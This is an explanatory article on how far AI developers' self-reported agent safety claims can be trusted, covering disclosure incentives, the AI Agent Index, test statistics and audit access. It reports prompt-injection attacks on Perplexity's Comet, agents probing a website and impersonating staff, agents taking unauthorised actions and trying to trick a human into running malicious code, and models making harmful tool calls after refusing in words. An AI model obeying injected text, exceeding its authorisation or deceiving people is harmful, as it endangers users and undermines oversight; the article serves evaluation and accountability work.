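# How reliable is what AI developers say about the safety of their own agents?

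## What do developers publish about the safety of their agents?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment form, with limited human involvement. Because an agent can book a hotel rather than just recommend one, as a chatbot would, its mistakes have direct consequences. It may spend money, delete files or send private data to a stranger before anyone notices. Attackers can also make an agent act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection.

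Most of the public information about how well agents handle such risks comes from self-reports, which are statements by the companies that build or sell agents about the safety of their own products. Some are long documents of test results, and others are a single line on a sales page. A reader judging a self-report needs to know who ran the tests and on which system.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The model is the trained AI system that reasons and chooses actions. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around it. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. Anthropic's example is an agent that files receipts after a business trip. Without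 tools, the model can read a receipt but cannot submit it. The harness might include an instruction never to submit an expense without confirmation. The agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes are different too.

The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model: prompts, memory, retry rules and the code that turns the model's output into actions. Permissions determine how much harm a tool can do. An agent that is only allowed to read a calendar poses less risk than one that is also allowed to send invitations from it.

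A safety result for the model alone does not carry over to the finished agent. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that evaluators should assess model and harness as a pair. Part of Liu's evidence concerns capability. An iterative agent loop raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored without one.

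Experiments also suggest that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refuse in conversation with what they do when they can call a tool. Models refused unsafe requests in words but still made the tool call, in some cases for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that read images as well as text. Every model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rose when it had tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate without tools, but its rate still rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change is already present when a tool is available, even if the model does not use it.

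A scaffold can also make an agent safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as agents, first without and then with a scaffold that makes the model reason about safety and gives it refusal as an explicit option. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90%. The 0% reflects the first set-up at least as much as the models, because that set-up had no refusal mechanism. None of these experiments measured the gap for a particular commercial product, but they do show that a model's score is a poor substitute for a test of the product.

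Agent vendors often do not make the model their agent runs on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 prominent products, almost all of which run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. When a vendor cites safety tests of a model it did not make, it is relying on another company's work on one component of the agent. Sometimes the customer builds part of the agent too. HubSpot, a business software company, sells templates from which its customers create agents on OpenAI's models. Customers may use these agents in ways HubSpot cannot foresee, without being able to inspect how the model behaves.

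### The documents a reader meets

Six kinds of document carry most of the public claims.

| Document | Who writes it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, at the release of a model or product | Tests, risks and safeguards, often with results |
| Safety framework | The developer, for the whole company | The severe risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds |
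| Product documentation | Product and engineering staff, for users and administrators | Permissions, confirmation steps, default settings, sandbox options |
| Trust centre | The vendor's security staff; outside auditors write some of the reports on it | Certificates, audit reports, security policies |
| Incident report | The developer, the affected party or an outside researcher | What happened, what harm followed and what has changed since |
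| Marketing page | Sales and marketing staff | Capabilities and short safety claims, usually without a method |

System cards come closest to evidence. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers attempts to bypass the agent's rules, invented facts, fairness, help with weapons, hacking ability and autonomy, among other topics. Other cards give far less detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that cards for models anyone can download frequently warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without giving the test protocol, the failures testers saw or the conditions under which safety gets worse. That warning is true of almost any model, so a buyer learns very little from it.

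A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's promise about its own conduct. Staufer and colleagues found references to such a framework for 15 of the 30 agents they studied. Readers can learn from a framework which dangers the company takes seriously, but not how a given agent performed.

Product documentation often contains the most specific claims and deserves more attention than it gets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts out read-only and asks for approval before it edits files or runs commands. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. A user can check statements like these. Engineering articles belong with product documentation and can be quite candid. In one, Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and acknowledges that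 the potential damage grows as agents gain access.

Trust centres mainly serve corporate buyers, and their certificates cover the vendor's general controls more often than an agent's behaviour. Incident reports can be written by someone other than the developer. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that agents probed its site and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during another organisation's evaluation. It reports that the agents accessed no private data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public disclosures and separates demonstrated weaknesses from harm that occurred in use. Its compilers warn that it is not a census, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

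Developers may leave safety off their marketing pages or emphasize other selling points instead. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

### Who did the testing

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own agent, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The developer has the fullest access to the model, the scaffold and the internal records, and it also decides what to publish.

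In second-party testing, the developer commissions an outsider to test its agents. For example, the security firm PacketLabs ran a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on HubSpot's agents, but HubSpot has not published the method or the results.

Third parties can test an agent without the developer's permission. In 2025 researchers at Brave and LayerX attacked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They found that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, and that a crafted link could extract data from services the user had connected to Comet. Perplexity had no say over whether the findings were published. Brave makes a rival browser, however, so even a tester independent of the developer can have an interest in the result.

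Some test results are hard to class as either the developer's own or independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, includes results on an attack benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. No developer hires Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the institute saw agents take unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code.

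Independent checks remain scarce even where companies test a lot. Anthropic writes that each company uses its own methods to test resistance to prompt injection and that "none are independently verified".

### The baseline: the 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues provide the most systematic count of what developers disclose. They selected 30 of 95 candidate agents. Each one acts with some autonomy, is open to the public, and either attracts wide interest or comes from a major developer. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents and thirteen are business platforms. They filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, as of 31 December 2025.

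Eight of those fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal test results, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields are empty. The share of empty fields is highest for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer discloses no internal safety results. The team found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30. It counts any outside testing of the agent as third-party, whether or not the developer commissioned it, so the figure doesn't show how many agents were tested by someone the developer did not choose.

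The Index counts four products with a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is generous, because the entry for Claude Code relies on a section of the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model, and elsewhere the paper lists dedicated cards only for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By contrast, developers of nine agents publish capability benchmarks. Staufer and colleagues see this imbalance as a weaker form of "safety-washing", which means creating an appearance of safety that the evidence does not support.

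The Index's team read public documents and tried some products' interfaces but did not test how the agents behave. The Index therefore measures disclosure, and a well-documented agent may still be unsafe. The entry "None found" means that the team found no public information; only "None" means confirmed absence. A developer with "None found" under internal results may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. A blank under known incidents may mean that no incidents have occurred.

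Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments, so most entries were not really checked by the companies they describe. The team read English and Mandarin sources and may have missed documents in other languages. Some totals also changed between versions. A February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the later version of the paper gives 227. The main findings stayed the same.

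The AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition in late August 2026, and no newer edition appears to exist. The totals describe the end of 2025, and developers may have published more since then. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), Staufer saw a practical obstacle to quick improvement because evaluations have to fit the context in which people use an agent, which is very hard, and only the very big AI companies currently do it.

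### Five claims about an invented agent

Suppose a small company sells an agent called Porter, which orders supplies and books travel for other businesses. Porter runs on another developer's model, uses a web browser and has access to the customer's payment card. The company makes five claims about Porter, all typical of the market.

1. Porter asks before it pays. The vendor may have built a block that stops every payment until the user approves it, or may only have told the model to ask. *AgentStripes* (2026), a set of criteria for judging agents, treats this difference as decisive, because an agent may ignore a rule that exists only in its prompt.

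2. Porter runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what it can reach. Porter still needs the web and a payment card to do its job, and harm can travel by those permitted routes. As described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its own designs after failures of this sort.

3. Porter resists prompt injection. The vendor might mean that it trained the model against such attacks, added a filter or measured a low success rate for attackers. Anthropic uses several layers of defence against prompt injection and says that even together they are no guarantee.

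4. Porter is monitored. The claim leaves open who watches, whether they see single actions or only monthly usage, and whether they can step in before a payment goes through. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs at all.

5. Porter is certified. The certificate may cover the way the vendor stores data and manages staff access, without any test of what Porter does with a payment card. Claims of this kind are common: the Index lists no compliance standard for only 5 of its 30 agents.

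## Why might a developer's own account be right, wrong or incomplete?

A developer usually knows more about its agent than anyone who reads its safety claims, which is a reason to trust those claims, but it also makes money when readers believe them. How much a reader should worry depends partly on the kind of fault the developer's account might contain.

### Four faults

A developer's account of its own agent can be false. Suppose the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, writes that Porter asks before every payment. If Porter pays small invoices without asking, a customer can prove the claim false by giving it one small invoice.

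A self-report can also be true but selective. Porter's vendor might test it against ten kinds of attack and publish only the three best results, all of them correct. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes the same practice in environmental reporting, where some firms disclose their relatively benign impacts to look transparent while hiding their true performance. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) describes a US government programme that let electric utilities report cuts in greenhouse gases project by project. Participants legally reported reductions for 1995–2003 even though their actual emissions rose, while utilities outside the programme reduced theirs.

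If the vendor writes that Porter has "safety at its core", the claim is too vague for any event to prove it wrong. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check the boast because the doctor has not said what "best" means. Similarly, nobody can check the claim that an agent "resists prompt injection" until the vendor says which attacks it tried and how many succeeded.

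Finally, a developer may believe what it publishes and be mistaken. It may have tested the model without the tools that customers use, or its scoring software may have missed successful attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that developers have limited ability to foresee the risks of their own systems. It also warns of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves, and of pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a product early. That pressure can lead to mistakes even when nobody intends to mislead.

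Readers need different evidence to catch each kind of fault. One counterexample is enough to show that a claim is false, but readers can't tell that a report is selective unless they see the results it left out. A mistake may be found only when someone else repeats the test.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have asked whether sellers will voluntarily disclose unflattering facts, and their best-known answer is optimistic. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many each box holds and may say as little as it likes, but it cannot lie. If it labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If it leaves the label blank, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even if it has no competitors.

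Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but not falsify it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Economists call this unravelling. The best firms disclose to stand out, then the best of the rest do the same, until only the worst are left, with nothing to gain by disclosing.

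At least one of the result's assumptions must fail for agents. Otherwise, the 25 agents in the AI Agent Index with no published internal safety results would all be as unsafe as an agent can be, which is hard to believe.

One candidate is the assumption that disclosure is free. Publishing a safety result takes staff time and legal review, and it may give attackers ideas. Suppose that the quality of firms' products ranges evenly from 0 to 1, that buyers pay what they believe a product is worth, and that disclosure costs *c*. Firms above some threshold *t* disclose and firms below it stay silent. Buyers understand this, so they pay a silent firm *t*/2, the average quality of the silent group. A firm exactly at the threshold earns *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent, and it is indifferent when

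*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

With *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the lowest-quality fifth of firms stay silent. A firm with quality 0.3 discloses because it earns 0.2 by disclosing and 0.1 by staying silent. A firm with quality 0.15 stays silent because it would earn only 0.05 by disclosing. If disclosure is free, the threshold falls to 0 and every firm discloses.

The cost of disclosure alone is a poor explanation for why so many developers stay silent about their agents' safety. In this model, 25 of 30 firms would stay silent only if disclosure cost about 42% of what the best possible product is worth. That seems far too much for a developer that has already run its tests.

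Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, argues that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and finds no support for making it mandatory. Disclosure seems excessive in the paper's worked example because four fifths of firms each spend 0.1 on it, which changes how much each firm earns but doesn't improve any product. Jovanovic cautions that the conclusion seems to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that firms cannot misrepresent their products. Agent vendors can misrepresent theirs, and safety information can also change what buyers do, for instance by persuading a customer not to give Porter a payment card.

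### Why the model fits agents badly

Buyers cannot check many claims about agents, even after the sale. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a better-informed sender in this position will, in effect, reveal only a broad range in which the truth lies.

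For example, suppose quality again runs from 0 to 1, and a developer wants buyers to believe that its agent is 0.1 better than it is, but no more than that, perhaps because disappointed customers leave. Buyers know about this bias, so they won't accept an exact figure. The developer can credibly tell them only whether quality is below or above 0.3. If the true figure is 0.3, the developer wants buyers to believe 0.4. Buyers who hear "low" assume 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and buyers who hear "high" assume 0.65, the middle of the upper range. Both are 0.25 away from 0.4, so the developer has no reason to prefer one message to the other. If the bias reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly tell buyers anything about quality. Vague safety pages are roughly what this theory predicts.

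According to Grossman, a seller can offer a warranty in place of a claim about quality when buyers cannot check quality but can see a breakdown. Porter's vendor could promise to refund every payment that the customer did not approve, and that promise would cost a careless vendor more than a careful one. A warranty works less well for private data, because the customer may never learn of a leak.

Buyers may also fail to notice what is missing. In another version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a few of the observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. These buyers are still not fooled, because they know how many observations exist and assume that the missing ones are no better than the worst one reported. But someone choosing an agent rarely knows how many tests the developer ran. Milgrom suggests treating the number of observations as uncertain, but leaves that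 problem to others.

Some evidence suggests that users do not avoid models that come with little safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found almost no relation between the amount of safety and governance documentation a model had and its download count. The measure is crude because it counts keywords, and the study covers models rather than finished agents. Still, if users treated missing safety information as a warning, the better-documented models should have been downloaded more.

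The most serious difficulty is that the developer may never have run the test. Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If buyers cannot tell whether a firm has any information, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a firm with nothing to report.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that disclosure is free but only three quarters of developers have tested their agents. The threshold for disclosing is now a quality of 1/3, and half of all developers stay silent. Half of these silent developers have not tested their agents, which have an average quality of 1/2. The other half are hiding a test result below 1/3, and their agents average 1/6. Buyers therefore value a silent developer's agent at 1/3, which is what a developer at the threshold would get by disclosing.

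Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, points out that how well this kind of hiding works depends on what buyers believe. If buyers were 96% sure that a developer had run the test, the threshold in the example would fall from one third to one sixth. Silence should therefore count more against a large AI company with its own testing staff than against a small vendor that may have tested nothing. The small vendor's customers still have reason to worry, because an untested agent may be just as dangerous as one with a bad result.

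### The case for believing developers

A developer can see its agent's training, internal records, earlier versions and failed tests, while an outside tester without special access sees only the finished product. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside checking, accept that companies benefit from this knowledge and that assessors often lack the access to judge risk properly. A careful self-report may be the only source of information about a danger that does not show up in ordinary use.

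Some omissions are also responsible. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard could help criminals do the same, and developers have good reason to withhold details of how someone might use a model to build a weapon. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer left something out for safety or to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Several contributors to their proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the observation still holds.

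Repeat business gives developers another reason to be accurate. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyer again, to make the temptation to hide bad news as strong as possible. But most agent vendors want customers to renew, and a customer who catches a false claim can leave. This incentive protects customers best against failures they can see. It does little to stop a careless vendor from making the same claims as a careful one while spending less. Brundage and colleagues consider such imitation a real danger in this market.

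Developers sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic has described failures in its own designs for containing agents, and developers' incident reports from 2026 contain further admissions. Such admissions are easy to believe, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, but it is less clear whether they should make readers trust the rest of the report.

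Suppose half of developers publish every serious flaw they find, and the other half publish a flaw only when it suits them. If a selective developer would admit to a particular flaw half the time, then after an admission the chance that the developer publishes every serious flaw rises from 50% to 67%. If a selective developer would admit to it only one time in twenty, the chance rises to 95%. If the flaw was about to become public anyway, both kinds would admit to it, and the chance stays at 50%. An admission therefore deserves the most credit when it damages the developer and nobody else could have forced it. Small admissions deserve much less, especially if developers learn that readers reward them.

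Even a costly admission is evidence only of honesty. An honest developer can still run a poor test.

### Safety-washing and the price of candour

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which Lyon and Maxwell define as publishing true, positive information about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the negative, so that the company looks better than it deserves. Others also use both terms for false claims.

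In the "weaker form" that Staufer and colleagues see among agent developers, safety and ethics frameworks stay at a high level, and developers disclose only some of the evidence a reader would need to judge the risk. Developers can do both without making a false statement. Since the Index measures only disclosure, it cannot distinguish developers that withhold results from those that never ran the tests. Staufer and colleagues also recognise that companies could cite the Index selectively to make inadequate safety measures look legitimate.

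If critics punish developers for incomplete reports, developers may learn to publish nothing. Claude Code is the only agent in the Index with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus have information in just one each. Critics looking for weaknesses to quote will therefore find far more material about Claude Code. Lyon and Maxwell describe the same problem among oil companies. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which often publicised its efforts on global warming, but gave less attention to Exxon, an outspoken sceptic about climate change.

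In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist scrutinises firms that report only good news and punishes any it catches hiding bad news. More pressure reduces greenwashing, but it also leads some firms to disclose less, and strong performers may stop disclosing altogether. The result is theoretical, but Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews that fit it, in which many managers said they did little or nothing to promote their companies' good deeds.

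This is a reason to press silent developers at least as hard as those that publish something, though it doesn't excuse selective reports. Lyon and Maxwell find that firms with poor expected records greenwash less when they adopt an environmental management system. Such a system gives a firm better information about its own performance, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Agent developers could do something similar by publishing a list of every safety test they run, including those whose results they keep private. Readers could then see which results were missing, and developers would find it hard to explain why.

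Requiring developers to list every test could also change which tests they run. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, model a seller who decides what evidence to gather and may pay a third party to certify it. In their model, the buyer is always better off when it cannot watch the seller gather the evidence. Real buyers of agents are less shrewd than the model's buyers, but a developer that must list every test may still avoid the ones it expects its agent to fail.

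## Which safety claims can an outsider test?

A customer with an ordinary account can check some claims about an agent in a few minutes. Checking others requires thousands of runs, or records that only the developer has. At least one kind of claim cannot be checked with any existing test.

### Four groups of claims

| Who can test the claim | Examples | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any user | Porter, the invented purchasing agent, asks before it pays. The user can stop it partway through a task. | An ordinary account |
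| A tester with many runs and permission | Hidden instructions succeed against Porter less than 1% of the time. | Hundreds or thousands of runs, dummy accounts, the vendor's consent |
| Someone with internal access | Staff monitor every run. The sandbox blocks all but a few websites. The developer's own staff use its agents under the same rules as customers. | Logs, configuration files, code, interviews with staff |
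| Nobody at present | The model has no hidden aim. | A method that researchers do not yet have |

Some claims about real products are as easy to test as the claim that Porter asks before it pays. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, the company's browser agent cannot sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. Any user can test this by trying to get the agent to do either.

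A user should test each way the agent can start work. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues found that agents triggered automatically, for example by a change in a database, can act without approval. A customer who tested only the chat window would miss this.

The claim about hidden instructions is about a rate, so a few runs provide little evidence. Testing it also requires attacking the vendor's product, so permission matters.

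Claims in the third group concern things that never appear on a user's screen. Suppose Porter's vendor says that its staff watch every run. A customer could make Porter do something suspicious and wait for a phone call. If nobody calls, the customer can't tell whether the run went unwatched or somebody watched it and saw no reason to act. A user who reaches a forbidden website has found a hole in the sandbox, but failing to reach one doesn't rule out holes. Documentation would help, but Staufer and colleagues found that developers document a sandbox or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 agents in their index.

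A claim's wording can change who is able to test it. Any user can see Porter ask for approval, but only someone who reads the code can confirm that the software would block a payment if Porter failed to ask.

Even with full access, an outsider could not be sure whether a model has a hidden aim, meaning a goal that it pursues only when it can do so unnoticed. Such a model would behave well in tests, just as a model without a hidden aim would, and researchers cannot yet read a model's aims reliably from its internal workings. However, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, describes "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. This evidence is reassuring about today's models in general, but it does not verify a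 vendor's claim about a particular model, and it may not hold for later ones.

### Why a test can refute "never" but cannot prove it

One unapproved payment refutes the claim that Porter never pays without asking, but no number of correct payments can prove it, because Porter might get the next invoice wrong. Small tests are especially weak evidence, since an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure.

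A vendor that claims its agent "never" does something needs to support the claim with an argument about design, because a count of clean runs is not enough. It could show, for instance, that the bank rejects any payment without a code that only the user receives. An expert can examine that argument for gaps.

A single failure disproves a vendor's claim that its agent never fails, but it can support a claim that the agent rarely fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an agent fails 1% of the time or only 0.5%, and sees one failure in 520 runs. That result is nearly seven times as likely if the rate is 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would typically produce about five failures.

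### How many clean runs are enough?

Tests can support a claim such as "less than 1% of the time". If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. A tester therefore needs about 300 clean runs to support a claim of "under 1%", 3,000 for "under 0.1%" and 30,000 for "under 0.01%". If one run fails, the tester needs about 470 runs in total to support "under 1%".

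The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, at most 5% of 300-run tests would show no failures. The probability that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

A good test result doesn't rule out many failures. If Porter makes 50,000 purchases a month, a failure rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 50 unapproved payments a month.

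Confirming that a vendor has made a rare failure rarer takes even more runs. Suppose a vendor says it has cut Porter's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. By Kaur's formula, a tester needs about 4,600 clean runs before that result is ten times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. With 520 clean runs, the number of prompts in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

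Drug safety specialists have for decades had to assess the risk of side effects that did not appear in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require companies to use the rule of three to put an upper limit on that risk. Agent developers could do the same by writing "0 of 300 attempts, upper limit 1%" instead of "0%". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer may also have rounded a small failure rate down to "0%".

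### When the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that each run is an independent draw from the situations the agent will meet in use. It is easy to design a test that breaks this assumption.

Suppose a tester gives Porter 30 invoices and runs each one 100 times. If Porter's behaviour depends almost entirely on the invoice, the 3,000 runs contain little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit is close to 10% rather than 0.1%. Developers' published figures can be just as hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* looked at zero or near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. The paper selected only one result per developer, so it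 does not show how common such reporting is.

The test cases may also differ from real use. Porter may handle tidy English invoices without a problem and still fail on a blurred scan in Portuguese. Attackers are a harder problem still, because instead of picking situations at random, they search for something that works and then repeat it.

Another difficulty is that testers can only count the failures they notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a tester's scoring software catches only half of Porter's failures, 300 runs with no detected failures support a failure rate of "under 2%" rather than "under 1%".

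Testers may also fail to anticipate some kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the combined probability of all the kinds of failure that a test has not yet found. One clue is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, because when there are many, more kinds probably remain unseen. The paper tests its method on random draws from a complete set of 4,961 recorded sessions, so the true probability is known. Someone testing a new agent does not have such a set.

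To find out whether an agent could complete a long and dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, testers often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. The reassuring result is that the agent never succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten attempts at each. Testers could then be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of finishing the task is at most 1% over a limited number of attempts in use. That number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in use than it did from the prepared positions, which the test does not check.

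### Signed web requests, a claim built to be checked

Developers can make some claims easy for outsiders to verify. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites so the sites can confirm where the requests came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 in their index that did this, and found six that explicitly made their traffic look like a person's. OpenAI now uses the same method for ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, which several network companies still list as ChatGPT Agent.

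OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on chatgpt.com. The agent's software signs certain parts of each request with the private key. The website that receives the request fetches the public key and checks the signature against those parts. Without the private key, nobody can change a signed part or create a new request and still pass the check.

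Willison (2025) recorded one of these requests in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*. The usual browser label matched Chrome on a Mac, so it did not show that an agent had sent the request. The signature expired after an hour and covered the website's name, the request type, the page's path and the header that points to OpenAI's keys. It did not cover the body of the request, which contains the data submitted through a typical form.

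According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the message. For ChatGPT Agent, the website can conclude that the signer held a key that OpenAI publishes.

A valid signature does not show that a request is harmless or authorised, or who gave the agent its instructions. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent as a bot that end users can control, so a fraudster's request carries a valid signature just as an honest shopper's does. Someone who copies a signed request may be able to resend it until it expires, unless the website rejects repeats. Anyone who steals the private key can sign new requests until OpenAI withdraws the public key and websites update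 their copies.

A website can verify that a request carries OpenAI's signature, but not that OpenAI's agents sign everything they send, because, according to Meunier and Major, an unsigned request proves nothing about its sender.

Signing still gives websites much better evidence than a browser label, which anyone can copy. Website owners can check the signature on every request without attacking the agent or asking OpenAI for permission. The claim is easy to check partly because it is so narrow, and it is not a claim about safety.

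### What black-box testing misses

Most outsiders have black-box access, which means they can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two fuller kinds of access. White-box access lets a tester examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), trace its internal activity and train it further. Outside-the-box access provides other information, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

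Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and must guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. With white-box access, a tester can use the model's internal calculations to search for harmful inputs more efficiently. Further training can also reveal dangerous abilities that the model does not normally display.

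Black-box testers also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If Porter ignores a malicious instruction, the tester cannot tell whether the model detected the attack or a filter removed the instruction first. The difference matters to customers because protection that depends on the filter might vanish if the vendor changed it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows what the test contains can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

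For many claims about agents, records are more useful than the model's weights. A tester with a complete copy of Porter's model still couldn't tell whether staff monitor its payments. Developers often don't publish the records a tester needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The survey concerns scientific results rather than safety claims, but a safety tester would need the same records to repeat a developer's run.

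When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this kind of testing, known as black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box access to an agent lets a tester examine the finished product rather than the model alone. The best audits would therefore combine black-box tests with direct access to source code, and a tester who has only black-box access should say so when publishing the results.

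### Permission, bans and cost

A vendor's terms of service may forbid customers to attack its agent or get around its safeguards, even on their own accounts. A researcher testing prompt injection sends the same malicious text as a criminal would, so the vendor's security staff may close the account before the test is finished. Researchers without legal protection may also fear a lawsuit. These obstacles can distort what the public learns, because gentle tests are more likely to be completed than aggressive ones.

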